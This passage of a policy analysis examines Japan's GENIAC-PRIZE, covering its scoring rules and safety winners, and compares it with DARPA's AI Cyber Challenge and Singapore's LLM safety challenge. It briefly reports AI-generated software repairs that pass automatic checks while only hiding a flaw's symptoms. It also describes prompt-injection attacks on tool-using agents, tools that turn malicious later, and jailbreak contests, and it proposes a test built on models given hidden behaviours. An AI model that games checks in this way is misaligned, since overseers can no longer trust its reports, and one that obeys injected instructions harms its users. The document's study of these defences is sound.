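
basic search score = (20 + 10f − 5u − e) × 100/(20 + 10N)

N is the number of supporting documents in the key, f is the number the prototype found, and u is the number it missed. The last term, e, is a penalty for citing too many documents. With three documents in the key, a prototype could cite four without penalty and lost a point for each one after that. If it cited more than ten, NEDO stopped examining it. A prototype that missed the main document lost points whatever else it found.

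Only the ten or so entrants with the best basic search scores would go on to the remaining tests. Patent examiners would then review any documents that were not in the answer key. If they agreed that one could serve as a supporting document, the entrant would receive 10 extra points before scaling, and a substitute for the main document would earn 20, up to a limit. This was a useful correction because an answer key covering millions of documents is unlikely to be complete.

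The examiners also scored three other parts of the prototype's work:

- **Passages.** Each relevant document earned 10 points if the prototype displayed the right passage and lost 10 if it displayed the wrong one. NEDO multiplied the average by 10.
- **Reasons.** Examiners gave the written explanation one to five points for clarity, logic and completeness, and NEDO multiplied this by 20. It expected to give the top mark to about a fifth of entrants.
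- **Interface.** A prototype with all the basic functions started at three points out of five and could gain or lose two for ease of use. NEDO multiplied the result by 10.

The parts then received different weights:

prototype score = 3 × search + 2 × passages + reasons + interface

In NEDO's worked example, the key contains one main document and two supporting ones. The prototype cites all three and two others, one over the allowance of four, so its basic search score is (20 + 20 − 1) × 100/40 = 97.5. An examiner rejects one of the extra documents but accepts the other as equivalent to a supporting document, which adds 10 × 100/40 = 25 and brings the search total to 122.5.

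| Part | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 122.5 | 3 | 367.5 |
| Passages | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Reasons | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Interface | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | | 577.5 |

The prototype displayed the right passage in three of the four relevant documents and the wrong one in the other, so its passage score is (10 + 10 − 10 + 10)/4 × 10 = 50.

A prototype could score up to 650 points, excluding the bonus for extra documents. NEDO would pay a main prize only to an entrant with at least 390 points (60% of that maximum), although bonus points counted towards the 390. A panel of officials and private-sector judges would award up to 350 more points for the written proposal, which had to show that the technology could improve over time and be reused cheaply in other offices.

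Entrants needed a minimum prototype score to win a prize, however good their proposal was. NEDO gave the example of two entrants with 650 points overall. The one with 450 for its prototype and 200 for its proposal could win a prize, but the one with 300 and 350 could not. An entrant that failed to reach the later tests could not win a main prize, because a perfect score in basic search was worth only 300 points.

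### Who chooses the test

The patent theme's scoring formula left room for judgement. Of the 1,000 points available before bonuses, 300 were for how well the prototype's search matched NEDO's answer key, 350 were for examiners to award using their judgement within fixed rules, and the remaining 350 were for the proposal. But every entrant knew the task and the weights in advance, and none could choose a different test that suited its product better.

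Such a test rewards skill at the task the organiser has defined, which is useful when the organiser is a likely user and knows what it needs. However, the test gives no credit for solving a more important problem that the organiser overlooked. NEDO's formula, for example, has no points for correctly deciding whether an application deserves a patent.

Entrants could also optimise for the scoring formula instead of for useful results. In the worked example, each citation beyond the allowance takes 7.5 points off the prototype score, while correctly guessing a supporting document adds 75. Ignoring the effect on the passage score, an entrant gains on average by adding any document with more than a 10% chance of being accepted. A busy examiner might not want to read nine useless documents to find one good one. NEDO limited this tactic by capping the number of citations. It also chose the entrants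 for the later tests before adding any bonus points, so an entrant that guessed could lose its place.

Another possible shortcut is to look up the answers. The test applications were already public, and Japan's patent office puts many examination records online. If NEDO took its answer key from those records, a prototype with web access might have found the examiner's citations without doing the search. Using unexamined applications would have prevented this, but examiners would then have had to prepare the answers specially.

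In the safety theme, entrants faced a different temptation, because they chose the test. Their summaries show how much the tests varied.

| Entrant | Risk | Entrant's own test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT West, a telecoms company | Unauthorised copies and fakes of voices and other creative work | Altered files, including tiny changes to the data | Detected 100%, with no false alarms |
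| NTT Docomo Business, a telecoms company | Leaks, attacks and harmful or false text in Japanese | Several datasets, compared with existing guardrails | F1 score of 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Trend Micro | Hidden instructions that make an AI agent misuse its tools | Two existing datasets of attacks | Detected 99.3% |
| Ryowa, an AI developer | Hallucination | 2,400 questions from its own staff | No errors |
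| Another Star, a startup | Hijacked AI agents that buy things or send out private data | Two kinds of attack on a fictional website | Met its own targets, including at least 70% for detection |
| Kiyo Bank and Wakayama University | Hallucination in models that run on a bank's own computers | Benchmarks, plus questions about a savings scheme | About 6.7% fewer hallucinations than the best single model |

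The most impressive test results may not be the best evidence. NTT West, which later won first prize, attached digitally signed records to files so people could check their origin. These signatures are designed to reveal any change to the data, so a working system should score perfectly on altered files. Fake voice recordings that never had a signed record are a harder problem. Their effect depends on whether listeners look for a record and distrust recordings without one, which a test of altered files cannot measure. NTT West also offered other evidence, including reviews by outside experts and use of the system in a commercial service.

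Ryowa's test cannot rule out occasional errors by its entry, which it called "AI that does not hallucinate". Eight employees each asked 100 questions three times, so the test contained at most 800 different questions. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For 800 questions that is almost 0.4%, or about one wrong answer in 270. Even this assumes that the employees' questions resembled those customers would ask.

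A detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms, because a guardrail that blocks everything will stop every attack. Trend Micro's summary gives no false-alarm rate for its 99.3% result. NTT Docomo Business reported an F1 score, which takes both kinds of error into account. If P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attacks detected, then:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

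ChillStack, a security startup, reported that it had caught about 99% of attempts to run malicious code through an AI agent, with an F1 score of about 0.94. By the F1 formula, P (precision) must then be about 0.89, so roughly one alarm in ten was false in its test data. The proportion of false alarms could be far higher in real use, where attacks are much rarer than in a typical test.

Entrants can mislead judges without inventing any results. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks on average, and its maker tries it on five sets of 50 attacks. The best of the five results will be about 95% by chance alone, and reporting only that result would be accurate but misleading. Entrants may also be tempted to measure something easy to count instead of the risk itself. Genshi AI, which was trying to control concepts inside a language model, named false and inappropriate output as the danger, but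 one of its main tests counted how often the model used words related to cats. That is a reasonable early experiment, but it is far from a test of whether the method reduces false or inappropriate output.

NEDO had some protection against these tactics. The judges assessed the validity of each method, could try the products, and had asked trial entrants to set targets months before the final. Another Star reported its results against the targets it had set in the trial round. This is better than choosing targets after seeing the results, although an entrant can always aim low. Much then depended on how hard the judges tried to break the products. NEDO set no minimum time for this testing in the safety call, whereas patent entrants had to provide five full working days.

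The prize's published results are inconclusive because NEDO's *成果発表カタログ* (2026) ("Catalogue of results") is based on the entrants' summaries, and NEDO declined to vouch for the contents.

Letting entrants choose their own tests also made the entries hard to rank. A 100% score on altered files and an F1 score of 0.90 on harmful text have no common scale, so the judges had to compare the importance of the risks and the quality of the evidence. A modest result on a demanding test could easily look worse than a perfect result on an easy one. The Kiyo Bank team, for instance, reported a small improvement on benchmarks and then tried its system on questions from the bank's own work. The list of winners does not show whether the judges rewarded such candour.

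An open contest attracts a wider range of ideas. Entrants proposed guardrails and security tools, as well as ways to stop people from relying too heavily on AI advice, catch invented details in hospital accident reports, and prevent robots from making dangerous movements. A fixed test of Japanese-language guardrails would have given NEDO a much clearer winner but excluded most of these ideas. NEDO could have combined the two approaches by setting a common test for one well-understood fault and keeping a smaller prize for work on new risks.

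Safety entries also had to reach a minimum standard, but NEDO did not publish it as a number, and the judges had much more freedom than in the patent category to decide who had met it. NEDO paid all three main safety prizes but no main patent prizes.

Better common tests would make it easier to run a stricter safety contest. NEDO was seeking researchers to develop some under a separate contract worth about 1.4 billion yen, more than six times the safety prize pool. It would cover the researchers' full costs before they had proven any results. They were to create test scenarios and data for AI used in daily life, try their methods on at least five products or services, and contribute to safety standards. The contract was for fiscal 2025, which ended in the same month as the prize ceremony, so most of the work would have come too late for the judges.

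## What the GENIAC-PRIZE produced and what followed

The first GENIAC-PRIZE ended with a ceremony on 24 March 2026. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, an engineering group that won a second prize with the startup Algomatic, reported more than 200 entries (MHI, 2026). NEDO's list shows 42 final awards for 38 projects, because four projects won twice. MHI counted these as 42 winning projects. Including the earlier trial awards for safety, NEDO awarded 560 million yen from pools worth 780 million.

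| Area | Pool (million yen) | Awarded (million yen) | Share of money awarded | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by industry | 350 | 335 (170 for factory know-how, 165 for customer support) | 60% | 32 |
| Patent examination | 210 | 10 | 2% | 4 |
| Safety | 220 | 215 | 38% | 6, plus 7 in the trial round |

Safety's share rose from 28% of the planned money to 38% of the money awarded because NEDO left most of the patent money unspent. If it had awarded the three main patent prizes, safety's share would have stayed at 28%.

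Some of the winning adoption systems still needed much work on reliability. The air-conditioner maker Daikin and its partner Fairy Devices won 60 million yen for a system that checks video of maintenance work for missed steps. NEDO's catalogue lists the system's accuracy as 91% at a training centre but only 76% on real jobs, where conditions such as lighting vary. This drop is a reason to be cautious about the safety entries' scores too, since many came from datasets or mock websites.

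MHI and Algomatic won 40 million yen for software that compares videos of expert and novice welders. Their remaining tasks included removing plausible falsehoods from its output and getting users to accept that AI will not give perfect answers. A cancer-care foundation and its partner won 30 million yen for an agent that answers questions about cancer, and the lender Aiful and its partner won 10 million yen for an agent that screens corporate customers. Mistakes by either agent could do serious harm. The entrants may have taken great care to prevent them, but NEDO's criteria included no separate credit for doing so.

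### The unpaid patent prizes

NEDO awarded none of its three main patent prizes. It lists all four patent awards as special prizes, worth 2.5 million yen each. AIRI, a company that has searched for earlier inventions on behalf of the patent office since 2007, won two. The search company ITS and the patent-analysis company Patentfield won one each.

NEDO's lists contain no scores or explanation. The simplest guess is that no prototype reached the minimum of 390 points, but an entrant could also have reached it and then withdrawn or broken a rule.

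The catalogue lists 31 patent entries, excluding entrants that asked not to appear. The 31 received a total of 10 million yen, an average of about 320,000 yen each. Patentfield received 2.5 million yen. It had trained its model on more than 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of patent text, and further training on past examinations raised the share of cited paragraphs the model could find from 42% to 70%.

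If the prototypes weren't good enough, the minimum score worked as intended and saved taxpayers 200 million yen. But the entrants cannot tell whether NEDO was looking for reasons not to pay, which is the problem Gallini and Scotchmer raised. NEDO could easily have reassured them by publishing the best score without naming the entrant.

NEDO awarded every main prize in the safety theme, where judges had the most freedom, but none in the theme with a numerical pass mark. The contrast is awkward for NEDO, though the safety entries may have been better, and two themes in a single contest are too few to show a pattern. Still, the result does not support the idea that a vague goal makes a sponsor less likely to pay.

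### What the safety winners built

NTT West, the telecoms company for western Japan, won the top safety prize of 70 million yen for tracing the origin of AI-generated voices. In its summary for NEDO's catalogue, the company compares its records to a family tree. When a voice actor licenses a recording, the system gives the recording a signed certificate, links it to the AI model that learned from it, and links the model to each clip it generates. NTT West secures these links with a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. A broadcaster could then check whether a clip came from a licensed voice.

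NTT West named two risks. The first was that convincing impersonations would cause social confusion. The second was that creators would avoid AI for fear of unauthorised use of their work, which would hold back Japan's content industry. This second risk is largely a worry about slow adoption and would count as a safety risk only on a very broad definition.

NTT Docomo Business, another company in the NTT group, won 50 million yen for chakoshi, a guardrail designed for the ambiguities of Japanese. It has separate detectors for five problems: leaks of confidential information, attacks on the model, harmful content, false information, and risks specific to each customer. Customers can define what they want it to catch. A children's tutoring service, for example, could block subjects that a hospital needs to discuss. This makes chakoshi more useful, but how well it works depends partly on how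 well each customer sets it up.

Trend Micro won 30 million yen for protecting AI agents that use tools such as email and file storage. Many agents reach these tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI to other software. Trend Micro's system makes two checks:

- **Before the agent uses a tool**, the system compares the proposed action with the user's request. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains hidden text telling the agent to email private files to a stranger. Sending an email has nothing to do with writing a summary, so the system can block it.
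- **While the tool is running**, the system compares its behaviour with a policy on what it may do. This is meant to catch a "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well when the user installs it and turns malicious later.

The first check is probably weakest when the request is broad. If a user tells an agent to deal with an inbox, sending an email fits the request, so the system would also have to judge the recipient and the contents.

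Three small companies each won a special prize of 10 million yen. One of them, Another Star, built an open-source platform where AI agents from different companies can find and vet each other before working together. The platform is meant to stop agents from trusting impostors or obeying malicious instructions in another agent's reply.

IPconnect built a copyright checker for AI-generated images. It examines the user's prompt, then three AI reviewers assess the image from the viewpoints of a lawyer, a creator and a member of the public. IPconnect reported average accuracy of at least 80% in tests with human practitioners.

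Layer 8's entry, Trident, is a team of AI agents that attacks web applications to find their weaknesses. One agent surveys the target, a coordinator sends specialist agents to investigate anything suspicious, and another agent writes a report with suggested fixes. According to Layer 8, Trident solved 84% of a set of security exercises from the company PortSwigger in less than an hour. Layer 8 also reports that the US Department of Defense confirmed the danger of three flaws Trident had found. Trident uses AI to protect other software from attackers who also have AI, but does little to make generative AI itself safer.

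The winners differed in how much they planned to share. NTT Docomo Business already offered chakoshi as a free public trial. It also planned to release models, source code, datasets and evaluation methods, which would let other researchers check its scores and test competing guardrails on the same Japanese text. Trend Micro planned to publish its system design, test data and code for testing MCP servers. Another Star promised to release its source code and hoped to donate the platform to a standards body.

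NTT West had the least specific plan of the six. It wrote about a commercial service, work with academics and rule-makers, and future partnerships, but didn't commit to releasing code or data. NEDO had told the judges to consider openness, so they presumably thought other merits outweighed the lack of a commitment.

### Which kinds of safety won money

The following table sorts the safety money, including the trial awards, by the three meanings of safety.

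| Kind of safety | Recipients | Million yen |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and lawful products | NTT West, IPconnect, University of Tsukuba, Teikyo University | 100 |
| Security against attack | Trend Micro, Another Star, Layer 8, ChillStack, RAYVEN | 60 |
| Both of these | NTT Docomo Business | 55 |
| Alignment | None | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable, but no reasonable alternative would put much money under alignment. NTT West's system could help expose fraudsters who clone voices, which British ministers would call security. Teikyo University's trial entry tried to stop people from relying on AI instead of thinking for themselves, which has more to do with users than with faults in a product.

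Trend Micro's first check comes closest among the winners, because it compares an agent's actions with what the user wanted. It might also catch an agent that strayed from the request without being attacked. But it blocks actions from outside and leaves the model unchanged. An unsuccessful entry from the software companies Retrieva and Manyo went further. Their application attacks a language model with prompts tailored to a particular industry, then produces training data to correct the weaknesses it finds.

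Some of the prize money went where it was needed, judging by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s argument about harms to third parties. NTT West and IPconnect, which together received 90 million yen, both try to protect people whose voices or drawings others might copy. Most of the other winners protect the organisations that buy their products, and those organisations have their own reasons to pay for protection.

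None of the winners worked on stopping people from using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to produce child sexual abuse material, both of which the British government had named as priorities for its institute. None focused on bias, unexplained decisions or data poisoning either, although NEDO had named all three in its own call.

Five of the 12 safety entries in the catalogue aim to stop AI agents from being hijacked or exceeding their permissions. Judges can watch an agent obey a hidden instruction, so this focus fits the economic prediction that entries to an open-ended theme will cluster around risks that are easy to demonstrate. But many companies also wanted to sell agents, which could also explain the focus. The catalogue includes only the safety entrants that volunteered to appear, so the full set of entries may look different.

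### Large companies and the trial round

Including their trial awards, the two NTT companies received 130 million yen, or 60% of the 215 million yen awarded for safety. Trend Micro's prize brought the total for the three established companies to 160 million yen.

Of the seven entrants that kept a trial award, only NTT West, NTT Docomo Business and IPconnect won an award in the final. The other four, the startups ChillStack and RAYVEN and the universities of Tsukuba and Teikyo, each received a total of 5 million yen. No university won a final safety award.

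The theory of prizes predicts that entrants with cash in hand will do well, but the large companies may also have built better products. RAYVEN and Trend Micro both worked on the connection between agents and MCP servers. RAYVEN's gateway gives users access only to the functions that suit their jobs. The company reported that in its tests it blocked every attempt to corrupt a tool's description or gain extra permissions, with an average delay of 163 milliseconds. This result can't be directly compared with Trend Micro's 99.3% detection rate because the two companies used different tests.

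AquaAge was the entrant that lost its 5 million yen trial award by declining the final. NEDO's list describes its project as a decoy language model to defend against "multi-turn jailbreaks", in which someone persuades a chatbot over several messages to ignore its restrictions. The list gives no reason for the withdrawal. A token entry would apparently have saved the award, so AquaAge lost money by pulling out openly. A fairer rule would let an entrant keep part of its award if it publicly explained why it stopped. Other researchers could learn from that explanation, but not from a token entry.

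NEDO then presented the results at events in Osaka, Nagoya, Fukuoka and Tokyo between 31 March and 14 April. Its leaflet advertises them to investors and to companies considering generative AI. The Osaka event was at a business centre that NTT West runs. Investors and potential adopters suited NEDO's aim of turning entries into business within two years, but findings about new risks would be more useful to model developers and the people who write safety standards.

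### The 2026 contest

On 29 May 2026, about two months after the ceremony, METI launched a second contest without the safety and patent themes. It offered 600 million yen for adoption, up from 350 million, and 30 million for students.

For the adoption theme, NEDO (2026) asks for AI that relieves staff shortages in essential services such as medicine, care, farming and construction. The five main prizes range from 20 to 100 million yen, with about 300 million more for special prizes. METI estimates that the economy could lose up to 76 trillion yen if Japan cannot maintain these services.

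Before accepting an entry, NEDO looks for, among other things, an industry in which a stoppage would seriously affect people's lives or other industries. But none of its five judging criteria is about safety. They cover the choice of problem, changes to how the user works, the value of the example to other organisations, the quality of the technology, and feedback for the makers of Japanese models.

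The technology criterion comes closest to a safety requirement. Judges consider accuracy and stability, and whether the entrant has tested the whole AI system in several stages rather than a single model. Such tests could uncover dangerous faults, but the call doesn't require entrants to look for them. More promisingly, NEDO gives credit for failures that others can learn from, so an entrant could report a safety problem without ruining its chances.

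The rules common to both themes, which NEDO (2026) published separately, do not require safety testing. A winner can lose its prize for breaking the law, making false statements or infringing someone else's rights. Entrants agree that METI and outside researchers may use their information to study whether the policy works, and researchers will need such data to find out what the prize money changed.

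For the student theme, NEDO (2026) invites Japanese students, mostly aged 12 to 29, to join teams that will develop open foundation models. It expects the models to write programs that control robots, first in simulation and then with real machines. METI has set aside far more money for the teams' compute than for their prizes. Teams will compete on performance, practical skill and ingenuity. NEDO said it would publish detailed rules later.

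A robot that misunderstands an instruction can injure someone. To prevent this, XNOVA, a 2025 safety entrant, proposed a system that shows a person what a robot is about to do, uses a second AI to check the movement against the laws of physics and chemistry, and keeps the robot locked until both the person and the AI approve. The student call does not require anything similar, though NEDO could still add such a requirement in the detailed rules.

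METI and NEDO gave no reason in the launch documents for dropping safety. METI said only that it had chosen areas that needed more AI development or more skilled people. It also dropped patent examination, so it may want new themes each year. The turn to robots also fits a national strategy, described in slides on MAFF's website, to win more than 30% of the world market for AI robots. The government expects that market to reach 60 trillion yen by 2040.

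A prize theme that runs for only one contest is a poor incentive for lasting safety work. A company that hired safety specialists for the 2025 prize had no comparable prize to enter in 2026, and would need sales or other funding to justify keeping them. Companies that built adoption products could compete again for larger prizes. Their deadline for submitting results was the end of November 2026, and NEDO plans to announce the winners in March 2027.

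### Safety work outside the prize

Publicly funded AI safety work continued in Japan after the prize's safety theme ended, because neither the country's AI Safety Institute nor NEDO's separate contract for testing methods depended on the prize. The loss of the theme therefore matters less for the total amount of this work than for companies that need an incentive to turn it into products.

In June 2026, Japan's government released a draft revision of its Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan, about six months after completing the original, because AI had advanced so quickly. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft highlights the growing danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The government planned to seek cabinet approval after a public consultation.

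The draft includes support for technology that detects AI-generated content, as part of a wider effort against false information. NEDO had listed such tools as suitable entries for its 2025 safety theme, so companies that did not win a prize may find public funding here. Japan Herald gives no budget for this support, so its size relative to the prize pool is unknown.

The draft also calls for closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers on risks such as misuse. This could affect how foreign developers train their models and decide who can use them. The prize gave NEDO no influence over those decisions, although NEDO could use it to pay a Japanese company to build a better guardrail around a foreign model.

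## Competitions scored by measured performance in the United States and Singapore

Public agencies in the United States and Singapore have run contests in which the organiser builds the test, whereas NEDO let entrants to its safety theme choose their own tests. The organiser sets everyone the same task, keeps some answers secret and scores performance by a published rule. It may also run the entries itself, so that competitors can't pick which results to report.

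### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. ARPA-H, a similar agency for health, joined in 2024 and added to the prize money. Teams built systems that use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Anyone may inspect and reuse such software. Hospitals and utilities depend on it, although volunteers maintain much of it.

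DARPA paid for AI that makes other software more secure, as Layer 8's entry did in Japan, and not for research on the safety of AI models. The scoring did not measure whether criminals could misuse the winning systems or how the language models inside them might misbehave. But the contest was a far larger trial of the prize format than Japan's, and researchers have studied it in much more detail.

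DARPA paid in stages. In March 2024, seven small firms won awards in a separate track that required a technical paper, according to a timeline by lkmidas (2025), a competitor. They won five months before any system had to compete, so this money worked more like a grant than a prize. In August 2024, the top seven of 42 semifinal teams won $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). The top three teams in the final a year later won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

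The semifinal and final prizes add up to $22.5 million. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts total awards at $30.5 million, which leaves $8 million for the small firms and any other awards.

Each finalist therefore had $2 million to help pay for its second year of work, about 60 times what NEDO offered a successful trial entrant. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, split equally among the finalists, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft had given the teams cloud computing credits for the semifinal.

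The early payments may have helped universities to compete. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) class three of the seven finalists as academic teams in *SoK*, a study of the final. Three of the four organisations behind the winner, Team Atlanta, were universities. No university won a final safety award in Japan, but universities may simply be stronger in the field of the US competition.

The credits may also have helped the companies that gave them. In the final, about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one team used an open model that it had trained further itself. Zhang and colleagues think the others saw commercial models as cheaper and more predictable.

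### Planting flaws and counting repairs

For the final, the organisers copied 24 real software projects and planted 63 flaws in them. Most were new flaws based on old ones, so that no language model could have learned the answers in training. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on compute and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not intervene once their systems were running.

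| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists, for instance by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another security tool's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers based these weights on how much of a developer's time each submission would save, or waste if it was wrong. Except for bundles, a correct submission was worth half as much at the deadline as at the start. The organisers then reduced a team's points on each challenge according to its accuracy. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit this formula, where r is the share of submissions that were correct:

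accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost no points. At 50% it lost 6% of its points, and at 40% it lost 13%. Teams could therefore submit one wrong answer for every right one and lose few points, which let them try risky techniques. But fewer than a third of the repairs from Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, were correct, and the penalties moved it from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

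Between them, the seven teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. Some of this improvement probably came from better organisation of the competition. In the semifinal, for example, a system had to prove a flaw existed before it could get credit for repairing it, which put systems that were better at repair at a disadvantage. The organisers dropped this rule for the final and held three unscored rehearsals.

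DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison is too generous because those rewards are for unknown flaws in real products, whereas a "task", according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, could be any successful submission in the table above. The presentation lists total spending on compute and language models as $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that a team repaired, excluding two years of engineers' pay.

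The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, with repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with repairs for 12. Outside engineers eventually reproduced 27 issues. Woeste, whose organisation oversaw this work, reports that some posed no real security concern. Developers had already fixed others, and one project's documentation tells users to expect the kind of error the systems reported.

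### Payments for use after the prize

Teams had to publish their systems as open source to collect their prize money, and DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* reported in September 2025 that all seven had done so. But Chin, Kim and colleagues, in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams" because they relied on cloud infrastructure from the contest that no longer existed. Chin and colleagues were presenting their own remedy, however, and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, had also released a laptop version of its system. Still, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar obstacle. Teams in the final had budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small group of volunteers needs a cheap system that runs on one machine.

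DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to get the systems into use. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA reviewed the finalists' proposals to search important software and tracked how they worked with the software's maintainers. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total, so it had to help at least 20 projects to earn the maximum and had little reason to collect minor flaws in a single program. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

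DARPA tied a security result to adoption, but it paid for performance first and for use separately, unlike the sponsors of the American refrigerator prize. The two goals also conflict less here than in most of GENIAC, because the product DARPA wanted people to adopt was itself a security tool.

Several teams have reported further finds:

| Team | Flaws found since the contest | Progress on repairs |
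|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | Maintainers had fixed 9 and confirmed 8 more |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in Linux and related components, 10 in other software | Not given |

These figures come from Woeste and may overlap with the 83. They mostly show the contest's own teams searching other people's software, which is useful but is weak evidence that maintainers have adopted the tools. The Open Source Security Foundation is trying to increase adoption. In April 2026 it took in OSS-CRS, the project by Chin and colleagues to make the systems work outside the contest (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

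Maintainers also need time to deal with what the tools find. Many already receive large numbers of poor reports, so OSTIF, the non-profit where Woeste works, helps check findings before maintainers see them. If that checking relies on donated labour, making flaws easier to find could just move the bottleneck to checking.

It is also hard to say how many of these flaws would have gone unnoticed without DARPA. Zhang and colleagues point out that general-purpose models released in early 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, are very good at finding and repairing flaws. Some of the contest's tools may soon be obsolete, but the teams' experience of combining language models with older methods could remain useful.

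### Singapore's challenge for language models

Singapore's contest did deal with the safety of AI models. AI Singapore, a national programme to build the country's AI capabilities, organised the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models with an office of the Cyber Security Agency that turns security research into products. The government's defence technology agency, DSTA, supported it. The organisers justified the contest by arguing that securing models would reduce risks and build trust in the use of AI, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* (2024). British and Japanese officials have made much the same argument.

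In the first track, from July to September 2024, teams of attackers wrote programs to get language models to produce material that the models' developers had trained them to refuse, such as help with fraud. The track drew 111 teams with more than 300 members in total, and 32 teams beat the organisers' baseline, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *2024 Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs (Track 1) Prize Giving* (2024).

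In the second track of AI Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs*, held in January and February 2025, defenders had to protect three models without altering them. The challenge's prizes were US$40,000, US$20,000 and US$10,000. DARPA's prize money was more than 400 times the total of these three prizes.

*Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers scored attacks. In the first round, teams knew the 50 kinds of forbidden output they had to obtain and two of the three models they would attack. The top ten teams then submitted their software, and the organisers tested it on 35 secret kinds of output and three models, two of them secret. Another undisclosed model judged whether each attack had worked.

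The organisers combined the success rates on the three models, a, b and c, using the harmonic mean:

score = 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

In their example, a team succeeds against three models 80%, 20% and 50% of the time. Its ordinary average is 50%, but its score is 36% because the harmonic mean gives extra weight to the worst result, so a team couldn't win by defeating one weak model.

Five human reviewers then checked the best five teams' results.

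| Team | Automatic score | Average of the reviewers' scores | Lowest and highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttack | 89% | 85% | 52% and 95% |
| Safety_LLM_AStar | 74% | 84% | 66% and 90% |
| ModelCrackers | 76% | 82% | 60% and 90% |
| ARedTeam | 73% | 76% | 54% and 91% |
| suibianwanwan | 67% | 74% | 59% and 89% |

The human check swapped second and third place. Four of the five reviewers ranked DeepAttack first and the fifth ranked it last, although all of them followed the same written rules.

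The Cyber Security Agency said its research office would help develop the winning methods and that the agency would use the findings to improve its own technology. Jia and colleagues published the attack track's scores and described the top five teams' methods. The defence track seems to have no comparable public report, which is unfortunate because users need defences.

### What the scores could and couldn't show

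Secret tests matter because a competitor can tune its entry to anything it knows about. In the first round in Singapore, a team called hacktech succeeded in 62% of its attacks on the well-known model Llama 2. In the second round, which used secret targets, its success rate on the same model was 6%. Its software may have failed for a technical reason, but scores based only on the published list would have greatly overstated its performance. DeepAttack's success rate on that model fell only from 96% to 91%.

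DARPA's organisers generally hid the flaws they planted well, but they labelled at least three with the word "flag", a convention from hacking competitions. A system could repair these by deleting the suspicious code. The organisers had more trouble measuring repairs. A computer can check that a repaired program still runs, passes its usual tests and no longer crashes when someone repeats the original attack, but a repair can pass all of these checks and still be wrong.

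Zhang and colleagues measured how often experts reject repairs that pass every automatic check. They gave software flaws from the contest to two AI coding agents. Experts rejected 38% of the passing repairs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 46% of those by a simpler agent from the winning team. Some repairs put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without removing its cause. Another stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

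DARPA's organisers also checked submitted repairs by hand after the final, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Without that review, a team could have earned points for repairs that hid a flaw's symptoms without fixing the flaw.

The final scores were also a poor guide to which techniques worked best. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to breakdowns. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why the second- and third-place systems stalled partway through. Even the winner failed without warning on a whole group of Java challenges. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied ordinary techniques reliably could have finished in the top three. Buyers want reliability, but a research funder would learn more from testing each technique under the same conditions.

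DARPA's results appear to have lasted longer than Singapore's. A flaw that maintainers repaired in 2026 stays repaired, but a high score against two small open models from 2023 is weak evidence about the models people use now. Safety benchmarks for AI models need to be replaced regularly, which a one-off contest can't do. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has repeated a separate exercise in which people look for faults in AI. Its focus moved from biased stereotypes in 2024 to data leaks from AI applications in 2026, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

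### Could a contest like this work for alignment?

DARPA could plant software flaws because programmers largely agree on what counts as a flaw, and a computer can often confirm one. Alignment researchers have no agreed test of success. The closest equivalent might be to train a model to have a hidden, unwanted behaviour, such as subtly favouring one company's products, and pay the first team to find it. The organiser would know which behaviour had been trained in, so it could score the entries fairly.

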